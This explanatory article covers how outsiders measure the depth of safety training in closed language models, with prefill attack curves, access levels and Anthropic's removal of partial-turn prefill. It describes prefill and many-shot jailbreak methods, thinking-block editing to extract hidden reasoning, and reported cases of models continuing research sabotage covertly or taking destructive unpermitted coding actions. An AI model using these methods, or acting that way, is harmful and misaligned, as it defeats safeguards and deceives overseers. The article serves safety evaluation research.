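# Measuring the safety robustness of closed AI models without access to their weights

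## Alignment depth and the levels of access to a model

The safety robustness of a language model is how well it keeps declining harmful requests when someone interferes with its normal operation. Developers of many leading models keep the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text and get text back. These are called closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and measure how far safety training has changed the model. Outsiders have to estimate this for a closed model from what the API lets them do: begin the model's answer for it, read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, change how the software picks from those words, train a private copy, or send the same request many times.

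The quantities that researchers try to estimate for closed models come from work on open models, chiefly *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). They found that safety training had mainly affected the first few words of answers from two widely used open models, and that much of the safety was lost once an answer had got past those words.

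### From tokens to refusals

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model is therefore a rule, $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})$, that gives a probability distribution over the $k$-th token of the answer, $y_k$, for any request $x$ and any preceding answer tokens $y_{<k}$. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote the partial answer, so if someone else typed the first ten tokens, the model continues from them as it would from its own.

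Developers make such a model in two broad stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on sample answers, and on judgments of which answers are better, produces the aligned or safety-trained model that customers use. The most visible result of the second stage is the refusal, an answer that declines the request. Refusals tend to open with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and one of Google's Gemma models opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

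A conversation reaches the model as one string. A fixed format, the chat template, puts special markers between the turns, and the last marker, the assistant header, shows where the model's answer begins. An ordinary API adds this header itself, so the model always generates the first token of the answer. Some APIs let the customer write past the header and supply the beginning of the current answer, which is called partial-turn prefill. Full-turn prefill gives the customer less control, because the customer can only place complete, invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, and the model still begins its current answer itself. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought between the request and the final answer.

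### Depth and its two measurements

Alignment depth is how far a model's safe behavior persists when someone changes the start of its answer, the sampling or the weights. Qi and colleagues call alignment shallow when training adapts the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They call it deep when the model can still return to safe behavior partway through a harmful answer.

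A model can look safe even if its alignment has no depth. Suppose, as a limiting case, that training drives the probability of the first token of a harmful answer $h$ to a question $x$ to zero and changes nothing else. The probability of the whole answer is the product $\pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$, so it is also zero, and a tester who only asks the question will never see the answer. But the second factor may still equal 1, in which case anyone who can supply $h_1$ as the start of the model's reply will get the rest of the answer.

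Real training is pushed towards this case because base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has been started. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%, and the same change reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training that only teaches a model to open with a refusal therefore gets most of the visible benefit. The usual training data doesn't teach a model to refuse after a harmful opening, because people who write sample answers don't include ones that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Reinforcement learning could penalize harmful openings, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces them.

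To find out whether existing models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to measure along. They paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked. Then they ran the aligned model and its base model over the same text and compared the two distributions at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

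$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models agree exactly and grows as the aligned model favors tokens that are unlikely under the base model. For illustration, suppose that at the first position the aligned model puts 96% on words that open a refusal and the base model puts 5% on them. If we group all other tokens together, the divergence is about 2.7. If both models give nearly the same probabilities twenty tokens later, the divergence there is close to zero. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

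The other measurement needs no base model. The tester supplies the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, lets the model continue, and has a judge (here GPT-4) decide whether the result is harmful. The attack success rate at each $k$ is the share of requests that end in a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 0% with no supplied tokens, 42.1% with 5, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first 5 tokens accounted for nearly three quarters of the rise. "Shallow" is still a matter of degree, because the rate levelled off with about four in ten requests not ending in a harmful answer, even after 40 supplied tokens.

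The two measurements changed together when Qi and colleagues trained the same Llama model further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal. In half of the draws, the break came at a random point within the first 100 tokens, and in the other half, the answer was a refusal from the start. The divergence at later positions rose, and the attack success rate fell to between 2.8% and 4.5% at all four values of $k$. General usefulness, measured by win rate against a reference model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

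The experimenters found a similar contrast when they varied the token-sampling settings. The original model gave harmful answers to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests, and the deepened model to 11.3%. The deepened model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights, though often less so than the original. Fine-tuning the original model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. A more recent paper, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), reports the same collapse in the opening words of responses. In five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07.

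Resistance to a bad start and resistance to retraining are thus partly separate properties, and the literature does not always distinguish them. For instance, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls alignment shallow in the sense that the behavior it installs "can be removed cheaply". This concerns the weights and does not directly address token positions.

### What newer open models confirm and revise

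Models released since Llama-2, which dates from 2023, mostly show the same pattern when their answers begin harmfully. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) plotted refusals against depth for several families of models, with harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests, supplying 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning models. The paper detected refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, which is cruder than using a judge because a model that drifts into harmless text counts as not refusing. The result is hardly better when harmful answers are counted instead, at least for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), it gave harmful answers to 96.1% of 384 AdvBench requests with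 a prefill. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) covered 50 models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable.

Training for depth works, within limits. The method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment* brought Qwen3-8B down to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tested a Gemma 2 model deepened along the lines of the 2024 work. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with about 1% or less for the ordinary version. This is a large gain, but the weak point had only moved further into the answer.

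Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, made a version of both measurements on the same models, which allows a check on how closely they track each other. They took Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B in variants without safety guardrails and trained safety back in with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One set of models got the pairs in random order, the other in stages from easy to hard. In place of the full divergence they used the suppression of the one token that actually comes next in an unsafe answer:

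$$s_k = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{before}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{after}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Suppression is the natural logarithm of a token's probability before safety training divided by its probability afterwards. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 under standard training to 9.0 under staged training, which means an unsafe token went from being about 27 times less likely to about 8,000 times less likely. The success rate of prefill attacks fell much less, from 41.6% to 29.1% on Llama, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen and from 34.2% to 15.3% on Yi. A plausible reason is that suppression is measured on one fixed harmful text, and a model that avoids that text can still write another. The suppression figures also come from unsafe answers that resemble the training data. Token-level figures show where training has acted, but they can't be converted into a rate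 of harmful answers.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal explanation of why training should concentrate on the first tokens. It starts from a base model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. If, after some position, the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token distribution, which training uses to change the weights, has a size below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. Training therefore changes little where the model is already nearly certain, and the updates fall mostly at the start, where the model could still either refuse or comply. The assumption of near-certainty is an idealization. In the paper's measurements on two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rises steeply after the first positions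 and settles around 0.5, which is high for ordinary prose but well short of certainty.

The same tendency complicates the idea of depth. If a model continues in the direction of the recent text, a turn toward harm can take hold late in an answer, even after a long and proper refusal. Lyu and colleagues conclude that distance from the first token is not the only thing that matters, and that training should teach a model to recover at any position. A curve over $k$ supplied tokens tests only disturbances that start at the beginning of the answer and continue without a break.

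The account of alignment depth needs a larger revision for reasoning models, because they generate reasoning before the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 prompts to four open reasoning models and generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. Once the chain was fixed, the answers varied much less between refusing and complying, so the outcome is not always determined before the reasoning begins. On prompts where the chain mattered most, the outcome was often settled in the first sentence of reasoning for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but more gradually for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

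A reasoning model's alignment can also be weak at the end of its reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal activations. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted refusal held steady through the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no drop. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that writes an assessment and an explicit decision before it replies. The divergence produced by training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. For such models, a tester must specify whether $k$ counts from the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. The judge also needs a rule for handling the reasoning, because it can contain harmful details even when the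 final answer refuses, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²*.

Recent results also cast doubt on the base model as a point of comparison. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that models with only pretraining refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. The divergence between the base and trained models therefore misses some safe behavior that both share. It can also overstate the effect of safety training, because the training that follows pretraining changes much besides safety. For a small Qwen2.5 model, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports a divergence between the instruction-trained and base versions of 23.4 on benign prompts and 18.9 on adversarial ones. A large divergence on a harmful request is therefore weak evidence of safety training without the same comparison on harmless requests.

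These findings do not show that safety training is only superficial. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fully aligned open models, with refusal removed, still gave far fewer harmful answers than one would expect if training had added only refusal. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the activations at a reinserted assistant header, with over 99.5% accuracy, whether the answer in progress was harmful, even in models that went on writing it. The evidence roughly supports the conclusion of the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that the findings fit shallow alignment in selected models and settings but do not establish that training after the base stage affects only style. Shallow alignment describes how a model behaves when disturbed and leaves open what it represents internally.

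### Two things that depth is not

The rate of harmful answers to plain requests gives only the value of the curve at $k=0$, although a low rate is the result most often taken as evidence of depth. After standard DPO, Yi-1.5-9B gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the AdvBench requests without a prefill and 34.2% with one. Llama-3-8B went from 15.6% to 41.6% on the same two tests, so the prefill cut Yi's lead from 13.5 to 7.4 percentage points. Qi and colleagues point out that shallow alignment can appear safe in pre-release testing and normal use, because neither causes the model to begin its answer to a harmful request with anything other than a refusal.

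Alignment depth is also distinct from the safety of the whole product. An API call goes to a system that includes the model, hidden instructions, safeguard classifiers that can block requests or answers, and sometimes a fallback model. The public may receive very little harmful output from a shallowly aligned model behind a strict classifier, while a product built on a deeply aligned model can still be unsafe if, for example, the company secures its accounts badly. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that a tester who sees only outputs cannot study input and output filters apart from the rest of the system. When a closed system declines to continue a harmful opening, the outside tester therefore does not know whether the model recovered or a filter intervened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*,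 warn against inferring the safety of the system or the company from a test of one component.

### What each level of access allows

Casper and colleagues sort access into a few grades. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its output. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Just below it is "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights. Commercial APIs do not fit these grades neatly. For example, a fine-tuning API lets a customer change a copy of the weights without seeing them, and the availability of such features varies from one model to the next.

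The table shows the two measurements of depth under each kind of access that occurs in practice. "Attack success by $k$" means the full curve of attack success against $k$, the number of harmful tokens supplied.

| Access | What the tester can do | Per-token divergence from the base model | Attack success by $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Type messages and read answers, with the product's own instructions and filters in place | Not possible | Only the point $k=0$ |
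| Text-only API | Send requests in bulk, often with custom instructions and invented earlier turns | Not possible | Only $k=0$; invented earlier turns test something related but different |
| API with prefill | Supply the beginning of the current answer | Not possible, though the tester now controls the text before each position | Direct measurement, but of the served system |
| API with token probabilities | See probabilities for the chosen token or a short list of likely ones | Not possible; the tester has part of one of the two distributions | No curve without prefill; the probability of a refusal opening is a partial substitute |
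| API with sampling controls | Change how the software draws tokens, and repeat | Not possible | Rough approximation: unusual openings turn up by chance, and the tester does not choose $k$ |
| Fine-tuning API | Train a private copy on uploaded data | Not possible | No curve without prefill; the training needed to undo refusals measures depth in the weights |
| Privileged access | Run agreed tests on internals under a contract | Possible if the developer includes the base model and full probabilities | Possible, and with filters switched off if the contract allows |
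| Full weights | Run, inspect and alter the model freely | Possible if the base model is also available | Direct measurement of the model alone |

An API that offers both prefill and probabilities allows more than either row suggests, because the two can be combined. Most outside work happens in the upper rows. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and developers that grant more access usually do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels and place the best current practice at the first. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

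The divergence column is empty in so many rows because computing $D_k$ requires the aligned model's probabilities over the vocabulary, the base model's probabilities over the same vocabulary, and the same harmful text as input to both models. The developer of a closed model has all three and can compute $D_k$ in an afternoon, but an outsider usually has none of them.

Incomplete probabilities are the smallest obstacle. If an API lists only the twenty most likely tokens, a tester who also had the base model could merge all the unlisted tokens into a single "other" category. Merging cannot increase the divergence, so the calculation would still give a valid lower bound. If an API shows no probabilities, a tester can estimate them by sampling the token at the same position repeatedly. This takes many samples for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of one in ten thousand appears about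 once in ten thousand samples.

The sum cannot be computed without the base model, because every term divides by one of that model's probabilities. An open base model from another company is a poor substitute. Its vocabulary will usually split words differently, so the tokens do not line up, and the result would mix the effect of safety training with every difference between the two companies' data and methods. The simpler suppression measure of Kumar and colleagues needs only one token's probability from each model, but it also requires the base model. Downloadable weights do not always solve the problem, since a developer may publish the safety-trained version and withhold the base model.

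Control over the text matters as much as access to probabilities. Qi and colleagues measure their divergence curve along a harmful answer. A tester who can read probabilities but cannot prefill sees them only along answers the model starts itself, which for a harmful request are usually refusals. The tester then never sees the positions where a shallowly aligned model would revert to its base model's behavior. The attack success curve requires much less, only a way to supply the first $k$ tokens and a judge for what follows. Prefill is the one API feature that lets an outsider supply those tokens directly.

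## Starting the model's answer for it: prefill as a test of depth

Until February 2026, customers of Anthropic's API could write the opening words of an answer from Claude, its family of closed models, and have the model finish it. Anthropic offered the feature mainly for controlling formatting. For outside safety researchers, it was also the closest public counterpart to the test with $k$ supplied tokens, because they could write the start of a harmful answer and test whether the model continued it.

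### How an API continues an unfinished answer

A request to a chat API is a list of messages, each labeled with a role, and it normally ends with a message from the user. The server formats the list with the chat template, adds the assistant header, splits the text into tokens and runs the model to generate the next token. If the last message is instead an unfinished one from the assistant, the server places it after the header and leaves off the end-of-turn marker, so the model continues the message from where it stops.

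Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a 2024 documentation page from the Claude 3.5 period, includes a harmless example. A user asks Claude for its favorite color. The developer starts Claude's answer with a disclaimer that an AI has no favorite, adds that it would pick green, and stops at the word "because". Claude then has to give reasons for a choice it did not make. The documented uses work the same way. An opening curly bracket makes the model produce structured data without a preamble, and a character's name in brackets helps it stay in a role.

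For a safety test, the supplied text is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$. The API returns a continuation drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, h_{\le k})$. Over $N$ requests, the estimate of the attack success rate at $k$ is

$$\hat{A}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(x_i,\, y^{(i)}_{>k}\big)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge rates the continuation harmful and 0 otherwise. The judge has to rate only what the model added. Otherwise, the tester's own opening would count against a model that broke off immediately after it. Sample size matters too. With 330 requests and a rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way, so small differences between neighboring values of $k$ mean little unless the tester uses the same requests at each of them.

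An API may accept a prefilled answer without having the model continue it. The server may reject an unfinished assistant message with an error, but it may also close the message and have the model begin a new one, so that the tester unknowingly runs a different experiment. Testers can check for this with a few harmless openings that stop in the middle of a word, because a model that is continuing the text will usually complete the word.

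### Partial-turn and full-turn prefill

That experiment is full-turn prefill. The two kinds of prefill look similar in code, and reports sometimes call both "prefill", but they test different parts of a model's training.

Partial-turn prefill removes the chance to open with a refusal, so the model will refuse only if it can change course mid-answer. In full-turn prefill, a new user message and assistant header follow the last invented message, so the model chooses the first token of its reply and can still open with a refusal. Shallow safety training has its effect at this point. The header may also help the model refuse, since Zhang and colleagues could tell from the activations at a reinserted header whether an answer was harmful.

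A full-turn test therefore measures whether a model continues a pattern of behavior shown in earlier turns attributed to it. A model can do well on this test even if its safety disappears after five prefilled tokens, so a good score is weak evidence of alignment depth. Conversely, a model might reliably recover from harmful openings but still treat a long record of its own supposed compliance as a sign that compliance is acceptable in this conversation. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as the more powerful of the two.

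The distinction is less sharp for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling software tools. An agent begins a new message after each tool result, so a tester can put it in the middle of a harmful task using only complete invented steps. This is technically full-turn prefill, but much like the $k$-token test, it measures whether the model will stop something it appears to have started.

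### What the tester still does not control

With an open model, the tester controls every token the model receives. An API with partial-turn prefill lets the tester control the opening words of the answer but little else, and each remaining unknown can distort a curve over $k$.

The customer sends text, but $k$ counts tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text than the one before it, so five new tokens cover about as much text as four old ones. Two models tested at equal $k$ may therefore receive openings with different content. Even a small difference can affect the comparison, because the curve can be steepest over the first few tokens, as it was for Llama-2-7B-Chat. It is safer to cut the openings at the same words and report both token counts.

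Where the opening is cut also matters. If a tokenizer has a single token for "sunflower" and the opening stops after "sun", the model has to continue with "flower" as a separate token, a split that was rare in its training data. Continuations from such a point can be odd for reasons unrelated to safety, and they produce dips or jumps at particular values of $k$. Anthropic has an endpoint that counts the tokens in a request, but it does not show where the boundaries fall. Cutting at the ends of words avoids most of the problem.

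The developer may add instructions that the customer never sees, and these can change measured safety while the weights stay the same. In its June 2026 safety report (or "system card") for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changing the instructions in its chat app largely dealt with this. A similar hidden instruction on an API would lower the harmful rate at many values of $k$ at once, and the flatter curve would look like alignment depth. If the hidden text changed between the tester's runs at $k=5$ and $k=20$, the curve would have a step unrelated to position. Running the values of $k$ in random order guards against this false step but not against the flattening.

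If a tester supplies the opening of a reasoning model's final answer, the model can't reason before answering. The curve then describes the model with its reasoning switched off, which may be less safe than the product most customers use. The difference can be measured on requests without a prefill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 97.92% of clearly harmful requests in its standard mode and to 98.94% with extended thinking, so reasoning roughly halved the share of harmful responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that this model was also more likely to comply with harmful requests when the tester disabled thinking or chose a low effort setting. A curve is especially misleading if the tester leaves reasoning on at $k=0$ and off everywhere else, because part of the jump at the first supplied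 tokens would then come from the missing reasoning.

A safeguard classifier can make a rising curve appear to fall. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40%, 50% and 55% of requests at $k=5$, 10 and 20, and a classifier reading the conversation blocks 20%, 60% and 90% of those answers, because a longer harmful opening is easier to recognize. The tester would measure 32%, 20% and 5.5%, and the published curve would seem to show the model recovering as $k$ grows when it is actually getting worse.

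Such filters often cover only some subjects. When Anthropic reran the biology requests on Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, the safeguards blocked every harmful response, but the overall harmless rate rose only from 98.43% to 98.76%. An average over all subjects would therefore combine biology results that mainly reflect a filter with other results that mainly reflect the model. Separate curves for each subject would at least make this difference visible.

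Prefill is still useful. A high rate of harmful continuations is fairly strong evidence that the model is weak at that $k$, because hidden safeguards would normally lower the rate. The main exceptions are when missing reasoning or a careless judge inflates the rate. A low rate is much harder to interpret, because the model may have recovered or a safeguard outside it may have blocked the output.

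### What Anthropic measured before the removal

Anthropic's own system cards are the main evidence here on closed Claude models. They have an important advantage over outside tests because Anthropic can run the model without classifiers. But they mostly rank versions against each other, without giving a curve over $k$.

The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 has a short section on jailbreak and prefill susceptibility, which reports that prefill sometimes produced harmful behavior in several evaluations. Anthropic noted that prefill was impossible in its chat app but available to developers through the API. A dedicated internal evaluation found a quite serious weakness in an early snapshot of the model, which Anthropic then reduced through targeted changes to levels only slightly worse than in earlier models. The card does not describe those changes or give the rate before or after them.

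Even without figures, the sequence suggests that susceptibility to prefill can vary considerably between two snapshots of the same model, and that developers can reduce it late in training. This agrees with what Qi and colleagues achieved on Llama with 256 recovery examples. A measurement on one version of a closed model is therefore weak evidence about the next version.

The same section does give a number for many-shot prompting, a related technique that uses full-turn prefill on a large scale. The tester supplies a long conversation in which the assistant appears to have taken harmful actions, then asks for another such action. Under these conditions, Opus 4 complied with about 25% of requests for harmful advice. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, had almost exactly the same rate.

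When clearly harmful requests came without such a history, about 1.6% of Opus 4's responses were harmful. The two figures come from different sets of requests, so their ratio isn't precise, but the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 25% also hardly changed over more than a year of new models. Sonnet 3.7 answered about 99% of the plain requests harmlessly, but its many-shot result was no better than Opus 3's.

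Anthropic called both weaknesses concerning but said they did not undermine its highest-stakes protections, because those include safeguards separate from the model's behavior. That argument is reasonable for the deployed system, but it leaves open how deep the model's alignment goes.

### Full-turn results since Opus 4.6

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reported only susceptibility to full-turn prefill, because customers could no longer use partial-turn prefill. Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable to it than Opus 4.5 in an automated behavioral audit. In this audit, an auditor model receives a written starting instruction and can then write the target's system prompt, play the user, simulate tools, insert assistant turns and rewind the conversation. Anthropic used about 770 starting instructions with three runs each, which it puts at roughly 2,400 investigations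 per model. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual harmlessness training was both auditor and scorer.

Unlike an attack success rate, the score behind that comparison is Anthropic's average of a judge's ratings of how concerning the behavior in each transcript was. Anthropic points out that such an average cannot separate rare but severe failures from frequent but mild ones. Two models with the same score might therefore differ greatly in how many dangerous answers they give. The tests also vary. According to the later card for Mythos 5, the judge scores full-turn prefill only when the investigator has used prefill, and the investigator chooses when to use it. The score then covers only some of the transcripts, and their number can differ between targets.

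Anthropic also updates the grading criteria with each generation of models and replaces the auditor and judge models, so scores from different cards should not be compared. Comparisons within a card are sounder because the auditor, instructions and criteria are the same for every target.

The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contains the least favorable recent result. The two share the same weights, but Mythos 5 goes to a few vetted partners with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 is the public version and has additional classifiers for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic used two investigator models and about 1,450 scenario descriptions to run around 2,900 sessions per target, which a third model scored. The card's summary describes Mythos 5 as somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models, but in the detailed results its susceptibility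 to full-turn prefill was about level with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and higher than that of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

The test ran on the bare model, so its finding that Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at resisting an invented history applies to the weights, not to the product customers use. In a smaller set of about 440 investigations per target with the production classifiers switched on, Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. In over half of the transcripts, though, Fable 5's safeguards had passed requests on to Opus 4.8.

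The Mythos 5 results also show that susceptibility to prefill is partly separate from cooperation with ordinary misuse. Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on cooperation with misuse in general, but it was more susceptible to prefill than either.

### Continuing a sabotage that has already begun

The most informative numbers in the same card come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It had models act as research agents and checked whether they would compromise AI safety research. The agent either started fresh or continued an invented record of work in which it had already begun to compromise the research. The testers had full access to the model's reasoning and used high reasoning effort and a temperature of 1.0.

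Mythos 5 did not compromise the research when it started fresh. When it took over from a record of sabotage, it actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% each for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. As with $k=0$ and larger $k$ in tests with harmful answers, a clean result from the normal starting point did not rule out a marked weakness further along.

Some of the invented records included reasoning. When a model continued the sabotage from one of these records, the institute found a mismatch between reasoning and output 69% of the time for Mythos 5, 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. A mismatch suggests that the model was acting covertly. The figures for the two Opus models are weak evidence, however, because those models continued the sabotage in only about one run in a hundred, so the percentages must be based on few cases.

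The institute says it is uncertain how much this matters outside the test. A deployed model may never encounter a record of its own sabotage. But it might take a small bad step because it misread the user, and a model that tends to continue what it started would turn that into a larger problem. One misaligned instance could also leave behind text that other instances continue. The institute was less sure whether a model that continues such behavior is also more likely to start it. It tested only research sabotage, and when asked directly, the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use. Anthropic saw the same tendency to continue in its own testing but did not consider it fully new or actively dangerous.

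Another experiment in the card shows a bias that affects any prefill study. Anthropic took real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, cut each one off just before the destructive step and let several models continue for up to eight actions. Anthropic had found in earlier work of this kind that a model looks worse when it continues its own sessions. This is a selection effect, since the sessions were chosen because that model went wrong at that point, and it is likely to do so again. Anthropic therefore drew sessions from several Claude versions and averaged the results.

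The same bias would arise if a tester made openings by cutting short a closed model's own harmful answers. The model has already continued those openings harmfully, so its curve would look worse than a competitor's on the same texts. Qi and colleagues avoided this by taking their harmful answers from a different model.

### The removal of partial-turn prefill

Anthropic announced on February 5, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilled assistant messages. According to the model's card, this differs from earlier models. Anthropic gives no reason in either document or in its later notices about other models.

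Safety and product design both seem plausible as motives. Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least Opus 4, and in its card for Opus 4.6 it treats behavior under partial-turn prefill as no longer an opportunity for real-world misuse. On the product side, Anthropic had moved structured outputs out of testing a week before the launch. These guarantee that an answer fits a given data format, and they replace one of the main documented uses of prefill. Opus 4.6 also introduced a mode in which the model decides how much to reason before it answers, which fits poorly with an answer that a customer has already begun. Both motives could have applied, and the public record does not show how much each mattered.

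According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, partial-turn prefill is not generally available to external users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model. The table combines this with the launch and retirement dates in the release notes as of November 9, 2026.

| Claude model | Launch | Unfinished assistant message | Status on Anthropic's own API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Continues it | Retired June 2026 |
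| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Continues it | Retired August 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Continues it | Retirement set for November 30, 2026 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Continues it | No retirement announced |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Continues it | No retirement announced |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Not supported | No retirement announced |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Returns an error | No retirement announced |
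| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Returns an error | No retirement announced |

On that schedule, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, will be the only Claude models for which outsiders can plot a curve over $k$ through Anthropic's own API after November 30, 2026. A study that uses them can describe how deep Claude's alignment was in 2025, but extending the result to Fable 5.2 would be a guess, because susceptibility to prefill can rise or fall between versions, as the Opus 4 and Mythos 5 cards show.

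Model retirements shorten the list further and make old results hard to repeat. As partial remedies, Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to several retired models, including Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and cloud providers sometimes keep a model longer. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February 2026, the model remained available through Amazon and Google. A researcher would still have to check that the model still supported the old interface.

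Anthropic kept partial-turn prefill available internally to its auditor model for Opus 4.6, because it helps a little in getting the target model to describe itself.

### Preserved thinking and the editing of earlier turns

Outsiders can now prefill newer Claude models only by inventing earlier turns, and since September 2026 Anthropic has restricted one way of doing so. The restriction concerns thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the reasoning Claude does before it answers. The API returns each block to the customer, whose program sends it back with the rest of the conversation on the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning.

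Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains the change as a defense against distillation, in which another company trains its model on Claude's outputs. A customer could get Claude to decrypt and print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. The article does not mention safety testing, but a tester who rewrites earlier turns to see how the model responds makes the same kind of edit.

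Anthropic's developer documentation *Preserved thinking* explains that the API ties each thinking block to everything before it: the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If any of that has changed when the customer sends the block back, the API either returns an error or drops the block and lets the model answer without it, and the customer can choose which. A block also works only with certain models, and for the newest models it works only in the account that produced it or a linked account.

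Whether a tester gets the error depends on the model and the age of the account. For Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the restriction covers accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every account. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says older accounts get the error only if they ask for it. According to the Anthropic release notes, when the API doesn't enforce the check, the block reaches the model unchanged. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, says enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

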